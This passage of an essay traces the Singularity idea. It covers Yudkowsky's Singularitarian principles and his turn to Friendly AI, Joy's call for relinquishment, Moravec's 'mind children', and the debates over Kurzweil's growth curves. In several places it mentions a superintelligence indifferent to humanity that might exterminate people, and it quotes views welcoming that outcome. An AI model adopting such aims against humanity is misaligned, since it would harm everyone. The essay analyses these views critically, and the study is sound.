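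The first principle, *Singularity*, concerns factual belief, but Yudkowsky left its content almost entirely open. A member could expect rapid economic growth that ended poverty, or a planet rebuilt as computers with every human uploaded into a private paradise. He thought these differences should hardly affect how people divided their efforts. This is hard to accept, because someone who expects only faster growth has no reason to worry about what a superintelligence would want. That worry soon changed nearly everything Yudkowsky worked on.

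*Activism* requires action. Yudkowsky roughly rated helping when an opportunity arises at 25 per cent, looking for opportunities at 50 per cent, and full-scale planning at 80 per cent. He admitted that for many members activism might for now mean waiting for something to do.

*Ultratechnology* is the factual claim that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Yudkowsky compared it to pressing a button rather than chanting a spell. People who also expected the Singularity to trigger Armageddon could join if they kept the two events separate and did not let prophecy affect the engineering. He also ruled out a Singularity that would happen whatever people did, because that would be destiny and not a natural event. This gave him an answer to Stammler's question about the eclipse. His movement had a purpose because its members' work was supposed to help cause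 the Singularity.

*Globalism* restricts what a member may want. Someone who hopes to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind is working towards a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Members must be willing to share the fate of most of humanity, even if they expect that fate to be extermination. Yudkowsky insisted that this was a matter of definition, not morality, just as a libertarian by definition favours liberty for everyone. But in practice it is a moral rule, because it excludes people for what they want rather than what they believe.

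*Apotheosis*, one of the descriptive principles, is the hope that every human being might go on growing in mind and character for ever. Yudkowsky said that this could never be a promise. His motive was moral. 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted to end that and every other form of suffering.

*Solidarity* contains the main argument for speed. Yudkowsky reasoned that if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would build a greater-than-human mind despite any safeguards. Meanwhile, nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, might produce a weapon that killed everyone. People could therefore choose only which came first, and he preferred superintelligence because an intelligence can have a conscience. He also argued that delay would leave people already alive to die of old age, and that enforcing it by coercion would drive research into secrecy, probably among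 rogue states or terrorists.

Most of this is factual, and the weakest part is the claim about conscience. The fact that a mind can have a conscience doesn't mean the first superintelligence would have one. Yudkowsky wrote, under *Apotheosis*, that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms. If so, both options could kill everyone, and delaying both looks more attractive.

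Yudkowsky treated *intelligence* as a moral principle. He thought humanity may be too young a species to understand the ultimate grounds for its choices, so people should respect the kind of mind that could discover them. He pointed out that almost everyone in the past, including himself when he was younger, would have got such questions wrong. This is a good reason to doubt present moral opinions, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would act on the right answer once it had found it.

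*Independence* meant that a Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, had authority over the others. A member who paid for a project and the programmer who took the money were using each other to reach the same goal, so the member was not a patron and the programmer was not really an employee.

Under *Nonsuppression*, members must not campaign to suppress a technology. Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology even though he believed it would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He expected a ban in the democracies to leave the technology to rogue states. He also expected that transhumanists who feared nanotechnology and those who feared AI would waste their efforts sabotaging each other, and that a law against one technology would make it easier to pass laws against the rest. He has since abandoned this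 principle for AI and now calls for AI development to stop.

Worley explained the movement to newcomers in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*. He wrote that a person could expect the Singularity without being a Singularitarian. Members thought the event was inevitable, so they concentrated on making it safe, but they also wanted it as soon as possible because they expected it to save millions of lives. Worley thought that the risk of disaster was high at the time, and that research would make the Singularity both sooner and safer. Research would do both only if people learned to control the machines at least as fast as they learned to build them.

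Worley reported that the boldest members expected a very fast takeoff between 2005 and 2010. Most agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. A disaster on that scale would be hard to overlook, so reaching 2030 with neither a disaster nor a Singularity would be evidence against their view.

### Mind children, and a proposal to stop

Yudkowsky hoped that humans would share in the future, but he did not make this a condition of supporting the Singularity. He wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity". *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a Singularitarian statement from 1998, accepts even "a painful death" for the entire human race as the only reward.

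Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already welcomed the idea that machines would succeed humans. His 1988 book *Mind Children* described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would outgrow their parents and spread into the universe. Krieger and colleagues include it among ten books that cover the basics of Extropian thought. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a 1994 article for *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, and that they would be our children. He saw this as a way to keep the long labour of evolution from going to waste.

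Much of the idea's appeal comes from the comparison with children. Parents generally accept that their children will outlive them, and many are glad if the children surpass them. But they do not expect to die early to make room, and they usually hope their children will keep some of their values. A machine might keep none of them, and if it were not conscious, nobody would enjoy the inheritance. Anyone who welcomes mind children has to agree with Moravec and Minsky that machines could have minds in the full sense, and has to judge the future from Chalmers's neutral standpoint, from which it matters more that valuable lives continue than that those lives are ours.

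Moravec's books alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), Joy accepted that by about 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) summarise Joy as concluding that the most powerful technologies of the twenty-first century were threatening to make humans an endangered species.

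Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, unlike bombs, might reproduce themselves and spread. A small group could also make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited biological weapons, which the United States had renounced even though it could make them.

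In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky marked relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" for particular technologies with a plus. The history of biological weapons gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Joy. Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme, which is roughly what one would expect from the principle of Nonsuppression. Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible.

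In 2000, Joy, Moravec and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what machines would be able to do. But Joy wanted the research stopped, Moravec was content for machines to replace humanity, and Yudkowsky was trying to raise money to build them sooner.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It set out to write a seed AI, a program of limited intelligence that could repeatedly rewrite its own code until it became superintelligent. After the founding, he wrote in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that much of the plan was already obsolete, that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and that it might not need to start an industry.

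A more important change followed within about a year. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. By April 2001 he still thought so, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would amount to kindness as humans understand it. He turned to the problem of Friendly AI, by which he meant an AI whose decisions benefit people and do not harm them, and which can become at least as wise as humans about moral questions.

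Before this change, much of Yudkowsky's position had depended on the assumption that high intelligence brings good aims with it. If that is true, the fastest route to superintelligence is also the kindest, because 150,000 people die with each day of delay. But a project that succeeds too early could kill everybody if the assumption is false. Yudkowsky kept the same forecast and the same wish to save lives, but he now had a reason to settle the machine's aims before building it.

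From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that began at Stanford University and brought the subject to a wider public. The organisers did not require agreement. They stated that some people work to hasten the Singularity while others view it as "dangerous, undesirable, or unlikely", according to an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The Summits were social occasions too. In *Transcendence* (Sirius and Cornell, 2015), R.U. Sirius, the first editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, begins the magazine's story at a pre-Summit party in the San Francisco mansion of the investor Peter Thiel.

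Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up a separate organisation, Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. In December 2012 it acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The researchers who were worried about uncontrolled superintelligence thus left the word "Singularity" to an organisation that used it in a much weaker sense.

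### Three schools and where they conflict

Yudkowsky had complained about the confusion several years earlier. In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he divided writers on the Singularity into three schools and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its strong claim. He called the prediction horizon the "Event Horizon".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
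|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Prediction horizon | Minds that surpass human minds will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what they would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
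| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can design still more intelligent ones, which creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away at the speed of electronics and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims support one another, so a person can consistently accept them all. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that people will soon create minds that surpass their own. Those minds could then improve themselves, and their arrival would make the world very strange.

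The strong claims contradict one another about the period after superhuman minds appear. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past that point to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the strong form of the prediction horizon, because the forecaster claims to know what superhuman minds will have achieved. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, which implies that the trend will change. Human engineers produced the trend at the speed of human thought, and there is no reason to expect minds running on much faster hardware to keep to it.

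Yudkowsky does not spell out the conflict between the other two schools. One predicts that superhuman minds, once they arrive, will rapidly improve themselves until they are vastly more powerful than humans. But if the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, as the other school claims, nobody can know that these minds won't decide to stop improving themselves.

Before that point, the strong claims can both be true. A forecaster could use a smooth curve to predict when the first superhuman AI will arrive, and also hold that the curve will be useless after that, much as Vinge did in 1993.

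Yudkowsky compared his own school's strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The outcome depends on whether that average is above or below 1. If it is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, then after a hundred rounds a single round contains more than 13,000 improvements. The comparison gives no evidence about which side of 1 the real average would fall on.

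### Nine meanings, and a change of vocabulary

Sandberg, who listed nine meanings in 2009, agreed that the three schools were the main groups and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. Four of Sandberg's meanings fit within the three schools, because he counted the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence separately. The two are different because a machine could become superintelligent without improving itself.

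Two of the other five are the inflection point, which was the Extropians' version, and infinite progress. A third is self-improving technology, in which better tools help people make better tools faster, with or without intelligent machines. A fourth is a phase transition to a new form of organisation. Single cells once combined into animals, and the Belgian researcher Francis Heylighen thinks humanity and its technology will form a global superorganism in a similar way. The last is a complexity disaster. As societies become more closely connected, they benefit more but also become less stable, until a crisis forces them to work differently. This Singularity would fit Ulam's description, since human affairs as we know them could not continue, but probably few people who say they support the Singularity have it in mind.

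Sandberg also notes that a singularity can be local or global, and fast or slow. One laboratory's machine might leap ahead, or the whole economy might change over generations. So people who agree on one of the nine meanings can still expect very different events.

Yudkowsky thought that a school of thought needed a thesis with premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. He objected that the inflection point only marks when progress is fastest, and that nothing follows from it. By this standard, several of the meanings on Sandberg's list still need an argument.

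By then some critics wanted to avoid the word. One reason, according to Sandberg, is that readers often assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss it as physically impossible. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people had used "singularity" confusingly in many different senses, and that it had acquired techno-utopian and almost millenarian associations, suggesting that a perfect age was coming. Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

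A researcher can use "superintelligence" or "intelligence explosion" without suggesting that the result will be good, which suited people whose main concern was that it might be terrible. The change in terms also let them study the question without seeming to belong to a movement that critics were already calling a religion.

"Singularitarian" meanwhile drifted back towards its first meaning. Kurzweil, who titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others used it for anyone who predicts a singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "elder Singularitarians". Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) reported that few people were willing to use the label. In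 *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), the transhumanist Cannon complained that people often took him for one just because he had mentioned Moore's law with enthusiasm.

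## 1999 to 2011: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the dispute over his curves

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for text and speech recognition and for music synthesisers, added graphs to Good's argument and Vinge's range of dates. He set out his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), explained it at length in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and built a long book around it, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005).

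According to the law, evolution speeds up because each stage builds the tools for the next. Kurzweil applies the law to technology too, which he treats as a continuation of biological evolution. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and our species hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 2001, he wrote, a fundamental change of method took only a few years.

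Kurzweil thought most forecasters missed exponential growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some doubted that anyone could read all of it in fifteen years. But if the amount read each year doubles, the job takes a little over thirteen years. The Human Genome Project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

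Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady ten-year doubling gives only about 15,000, but he also believed that the doubling was getting faster. The 20,000-year estimate is much harder to check than the genome one because nobody has a unit of progress to count, as biochemists count the letters they have read.

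### The argument step by step

For computers Kurzweil did have a unit, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This is a measure of price-performance. His argument from there to the Singularity runs roughly as follows:

1. Moore's law is only the fifth in a series of paradigms, or basic methods, for building computers. Before integrated circuits came the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census, then relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.
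2. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one runs out of room for improvement, engineers replace it with another.
3. Price-performance therefore keeps rising exponentially, whatever happens to any one kind of machine. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.
4. The human brain performs a finite number of calculations per second, roughly 10¹⁶.
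5. A $1,000 computer will pass that number in the early 2020s.
6. The software will follow, because brain scanners are also improving exponentially and researchers will copy the brain's methods. Kurzweil expected good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.
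7. Machines will then combine human pattern recognition with their own speed, memory and ability to share skills instantly. They will also improve their own designs, and most intelligence on Earth will soon be nonbiological.

The first three steps concern the price of hardware, and a person can accept them without the rest. A chip manufacturer could plan its business around them while dismissing the Singularity. The fourth step assumes that what matters about a brain is the calculations it performs. The sixth needs the most support, and Kurzweil knew it. He called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and in a talk for the website Edge he acknowledged that people disputed the software forecast more than the hardware one.

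The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns the first three steps into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, because a cheaper and more useful technology attracts more money. The equation becomes

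dW/dt = ce^(at)W, and so W = W₀ exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. It would explain the pattern Kurzweil saw in his 49 machines. But the model assumes that a given amount of computing always increases knowledge by the same proportion, however much people have already discovered. If discoveries become harder to make, c falls and the curve bends downwards. Several of Kurzweil's critics were in effect arguing about the value of c.

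### From one brain to 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity with the same multiplication as the Extropians' FAQ, but he allowed each connection 200 calculations per second instead of 1,000, which gave a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he estimated that a simulation would need 10¹⁶ to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and about 10¹⁹ to include the important details of every neuron and connection. In an interview about the book, he mentioned other estimates of about 10¹⁴, a hundred times lower than his 10¹⁶.

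The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. Kurzweil replied that even large errors would move the date by relatively few years, and his arithmetic is right as long as the growth continues. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which take ten years if price-performance doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years.

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity depends on two more numbers, the combined capacity of all human brains and the world's spending on computers. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book. Ten billion people, each with a brain capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030.

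| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Thousands of dollars spent in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing capacity in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2030s, factories would produce as much computing capacity each year as all human brains combined. He did not consider this change profound enough to count as the Singularity. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue on his website, he set the date at 2045, when the intelligence created in one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

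AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion. If Kurzweil had set the threshold at one, the same curve would have put the Singularity in the early 2030s, and a threshold of a thousand would have put it a few years later. The date therefore depends on how much machine intelligence is considered enough, which the curve can't determine.

The calculation also requires price-performance to improve faster than it ever had. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil fits them into roughly fifteen years, or one every six months. At the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, they would take until the early 2060s. His appendix projects slightly slower progress than the main text and puts the $1,000 machine with the capacity of the human race in 2049. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation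 than in his student days at MIT, and that the next billionfold gain would take 25 years, or one doubling every ten months.

### A curve without a special point

Kurzweil's double exponential, like an ordinary exponential, is finite at every date. He acknowledges this in both the essay and the book. In the book's *Epilogue*, he estimates the computing capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second and calls even that "decidedly finite".

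In the appendix, Kurzweil considered and rejected equations in which knowledge, W, becomes infinite at a finite date, such as the hyperbolic dW/dt = W². He thought finite matter and energy could hardly support infinite knowledge, and that a double exponential fitted the data better. He preferred a growth rate that includes W ln W, because he believed the value of a network rises slightly faster than its size. W stays finite at every date under that rate, but not if the growth rate is a fixed power of W above 1.

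Later accounts often mix the two kinds of growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "Singularity" to a function that shoots off towards infinity, but then describes Kurzweil's function as an exponential trend.

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no fixed knee. Any two stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical scale is adjusted, so the bend that people see on a graph depends on where the graph ends. A graph of computing power up to 1950 would have shown the bend shortly before 1950.

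Kurzweil's remaining claim is that technology will seem to unenhanced humans to grow infinitely fast, and that they will no longer be able to follow it. People who have merged with their machines would find the change less abrupt. He therefore disagrees with Vinge about the prediction horizon and thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. Anyone who relies on his promises about that life has to agree with him on this point.

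### S-curves and lists of milestones

Kurzweil tried to show that biological and technological evolution obey one law by graphing milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The graph plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. When both scales are logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil argued that this did not depend on his own choice of events, because fifteen lists by different people showed the same pattern. The physicist Theodore Modis had combined thirteen such lists into 28 clusters of events, which gave a similar line.

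Modis, by contrast, argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth usually follows an S-curve. The two are almost impossible to tell apart early on. If an S-curve starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling, an exponential with the same starting point and growth rate is only about 10 per cent higher by the time the S-curve reaches a tenth of the ceiling. Modis thought that what Kurzweil took for the knee of an exponential could be the early bend of an S-curve, in which case the quantity would grow about another hundredfold and then stop.

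The milestones are weak evidence. Kurzweil's graph gives two billion years from the origin of life to the first complex cells, and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. Each gap is about half the time between the earlier event and the present. A series spaced like that always clusters near the present. People remember recent events in more detail and think them more important, so a historian who made such a list in 1900 might well have found history accelerating towards 1900. Averaging fifteen lists doesn't remove a bias they share. Kurzweil is surely right that more happens in a thousand years now than did in the Stone Age, but the graph can't show when the acceleration will end or what it will lead to.

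Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection with his second step. He agreed that each paradigm levels off, but argued that the next one takes over and that a series of S-curves can add up to lasting exponential growth. Rabbits that reach Australia multiply until they run out of food, but he thought innovation created its own resources because each generation of tools helps design the next. He expected physical limits to matter only after the twenty-first century.

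In the comments on a review of Kurzweil's book, his defender Tyler Emerson wrote that computing had grown exponentially for a hundred years through five kinds of hardware, and that anyone who expected it to slow down needed extraordinary evidence. He also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. Another commenter asked why somebody who admits that the trend will end should be so sure that it will last another thirty years. Lloyd's figure shows that the physical limit is extremely high, but engineers may stop far below it because the next kind of hardware is too expensive or doesn't work. The trend has also continued through only four changes of hardware, which is a small sample.

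### Has innovation slowed down?

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, doubted that progress was accelerating. In a 2005 article, "A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation", he counted more than 7,000 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He found that the rate had peaked in 1873 and fallen ever since, and that American patents per person had peaked around 1915.

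Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to his own milestones. Huebner also divided the number of innovations by population, and innovations per person can fall while the total rises if the population quadruples, as it did in the twentieth century. Kurzweil's law is about total progress, so Huebner's figures do not refute it. They do suggest that each inventor was achieving less, as one would expect if c were falling.

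### Whether software keeps up

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, accepted the hardware curves but thought they proved little. In his 2000 essay "One Half of a Manifesto", he observed that software became slower and more bloated as processors became faster and memory cheaper. A small error in a large program could also bring down the whole system. He saw no reason to expect a millionfold increase in computing power to produce a mind if programmers could not write a reliable word processor with a thousandfold increase.

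Kurzweil devoted part of a chapter to this criticism. One of his examples was speech-recognition software, which fell in price from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000 while its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. His team spent years training one research computer to recognise speech, after which any buyer could download the result in seconds. He chose a favourable example from a field he worked in, and much of the improvement came from faster hardware. The example does show that a program that learns from data can perform better when given more computing power, which later proved very important.

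Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published by *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. As researchers study a natural system more closely, they find more special cases and need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, so the trend it describes could stop.

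Kurzweil answered within days in "Don't Underestimate the Singularity". He wrote that the molecules of a gas move unpredictably but the gas as a whole obeys precise laws, so technology could also be predictable in the aggregate. The comparison overstates how predictable technology is, because a gas contains vastly more molecules than the computer industry has firms. Firms also read the forecasts and can act on them. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who thought Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals".

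Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen thought. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information. Because much of it is repetitive, it compresses to about 50 million bytes, and Kurzweil assigned roughly half of those to the brain. He concluded that a design that fits into 25 million bytes must repeat the same patterns many times.

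His figure limits the length of the instructions but not the difficulty of understanding them. A short computer program can behave in ways that its author can't explain, and cells carry out the genome's instructions using a lot of chemistry that the genome doesn't specify. The neuroscientist David Linden made the related criticism that Kurzweil's book confused collecting biological data, which may well grow exponentially, with insight, which Linden thought grew only linearly. He noted that sequencing a genome had become far cheaper while the understanding of genetics advanced slowly. AI Impacts identifies how fast understanding grows as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators. It also notes that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so he has not shown that the software and hardware would arrive together.

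### Aaronson's long climb

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared Kurzweil's values, and would happily have pressed a button that abolished death, but he didn't share Kurzweil's optimism about technology. He had learned from theoretical computer science that people can state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how far away the solution is. He thought it sensible to work instead on easier questions whose answers they would need anyway. The more distant a goal is, he argued, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

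Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge. He argued that a problem nobody knows how to solve feels very distant, but that powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. Yudkowsky did not defend Kurzweil's date either. He thought that Moore's law was useless for timing a breakthrough in AI, and that not knowing the date should make people less confident both that it was near and that it was far off.

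Aaronson also challenged the idea that superintelligent beings would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs. He argued that above a fairly low threshold of complexity, every general-purpose computer can simulate every other one, though perhaps very slowly. If minds work the same way, a human could understand the history superintelligences make by following it in extreme slow motion. But a person who needs a million years to follow one day of that history would, in practice, be no better off than the writers Vinge described, who could not see past the singularity.

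### Software without a map of the brain

Hardware has improved more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil expected. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of AI hardware fell by about 30 per cent a year, so price-performance doubled roughly every two years. The formula in Kurzweil's appendix requires a doubling about every eleven months by now. The average over the whole history of computing lies in between. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports a 20-quadrillion-fold gain in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every year and a half.

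The sixth paradigm has not arrived either. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. Computers still run on silicon integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm. The latest points on an updated version of his graph are all graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once. Their makers got further gains from integrated circuits by changing the design.

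Progress in AI was nevertheless very rapid, because developers used far more chips. The same Stanford report found that the computation used to train notable AI models doubled about every five months, or grew about fivefold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of less than one and a half a year, and developers had to make up the rest with larger budgets and longer training runs. Kurzweil's model included growing expenditure, so this partly supports him. But if budgets alone made up the difference, a budget of $1 billion would reach $1 trillion in little more than five years, so this source of growth has an S-curve of its own. Extra hardware also doesn't explain everything. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined a recent acceleration at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that faster growth in training computation had not caused it, according to *Does it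 really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). METR guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research.

Large language models, the systems behind the AI boom of the 2020s, were built without scanning a human brain to copy it. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and their artificial neurons are loosely based on early neuroscience. In 2024 neuroscientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but they were still far from mapping a human brain, which has about 86 billion.

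Kurzweil had listed learning from text as a possible route. In 2001 he predicted that massively parallel neural networks would help computers read on their own, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. But he considered reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling route, and based his timetable on it.

This result doesn't fully support either side. Allen and Greaves may have been right that understanding the mind is slow work, but developers got around the complexity brake by building systems they did not fully understand. Lanier's observation about bloated programs was accurate for software that people write line by line, but it was a poor guide to software that improves with more data and computation. Aaronson's guess of centuries now looks much too long, even if researchers still disagree about what counts as human-level AI. The writer Dwarkesh Patel,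 quoted in the same November post, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026. Kurzweil was closer on the general pace of AI than on the reasons for it, although his record on specific forecasts is mixed.

### Quiggin on cheap computing and the rest of the economy

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) doubted that progress in computing would spread to everything else. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. A reader objected that publishing contracts had caused the delay, since the publisher could have sent a file. Quiggin's stronger examples were that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation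 earlier and that recent biotechnology had, in his view, produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

Quiggin took Moore's law seriously, however, and asked what would happen to an economy in which computing became a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. If people go on using computers for much the same things, at almost no cost, computing shrinks as a share of the economy and growth elsewhere continues at its slow pace. If digital technology instead takes over more and more activities, as it had done with photography and music, each of them begins to improve as fast as computing does. His example was communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year until about 1990 and at 70 per cent a year afterwards.

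The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is ε, total spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. If the price falls a thousandfold, spending on computing roughly quadruples when ε is 1.2, stays the same when ε is exactly 1, and falls to about a quarter when ε is 0.8. Economists call this a knife-edge because only one value keeps the economy on a steady path. In 2005, Quiggin thought the true value was slightly above 1.

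He suggested a reason it might stay near 1. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step in accuracy takes several times more computation than the last, so even an exponential fall in the price of computation produces only steady improvement. This is another way for Kurzweil's curve to continue without producing a Singularity. Computers could become a billion times more powerful while the things people want from them improve only gradually.

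Quiggin concluded that the Singularity was still science fiction, but that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for. He republished the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost* and saw little need to change it. He published it again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke about fusion is that the predicted date always moves, but Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 2045 in 2005 and was still 2045 in 2026.

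In November 2026 Quiggin, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied the argument to the companies building enormous data centres for AI. The price of using AI models was falling steeply and demand was growing fast, but he asked whether demand would grow fast enough to produce the revenue the companies expected. If superintelligent systems were developed, he wrote, AI would take over the economy. If AI transformed only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, society would still gain a great deal, but investors would lose most of what they had invested. He found the second outcome a little more plausible, but added that nobody could tell for sure.

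## 2005 to 2025: merging with machines and living forever

Vinge expected superhuman minds to end the human era, and he mostly declined to guess what would come afterwards. When people pressed him, he asked why they thought he had called it the Singularity. The science writer Adam Becker tells this story in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his 2025 book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future. Kurzweil was much more willing to describe what would come after the Singularity. He promised that machines would not leave people behind, because people would merge with them.

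Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would complete the merger of humans and machines, leaving no distinction between them. He made this merger the central promise of the Singularity. Vinge had also imagined close links between people and computers, but only as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence.

Kurzweil knew that many people would see this as a loss of humanity. He replied that the urge to reach beyond present limits would remain unmistakably human. This is an odd way to define humanity, since it fits an ambitious machine with no human past better than it fits a contented gardener. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2100 the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, which would make the biological part a negligible share of the whole. This future is hard to distinguish from the one Moravec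 welcomed, in which machines replace people, except that Kurzweil's machines would remember having been human.

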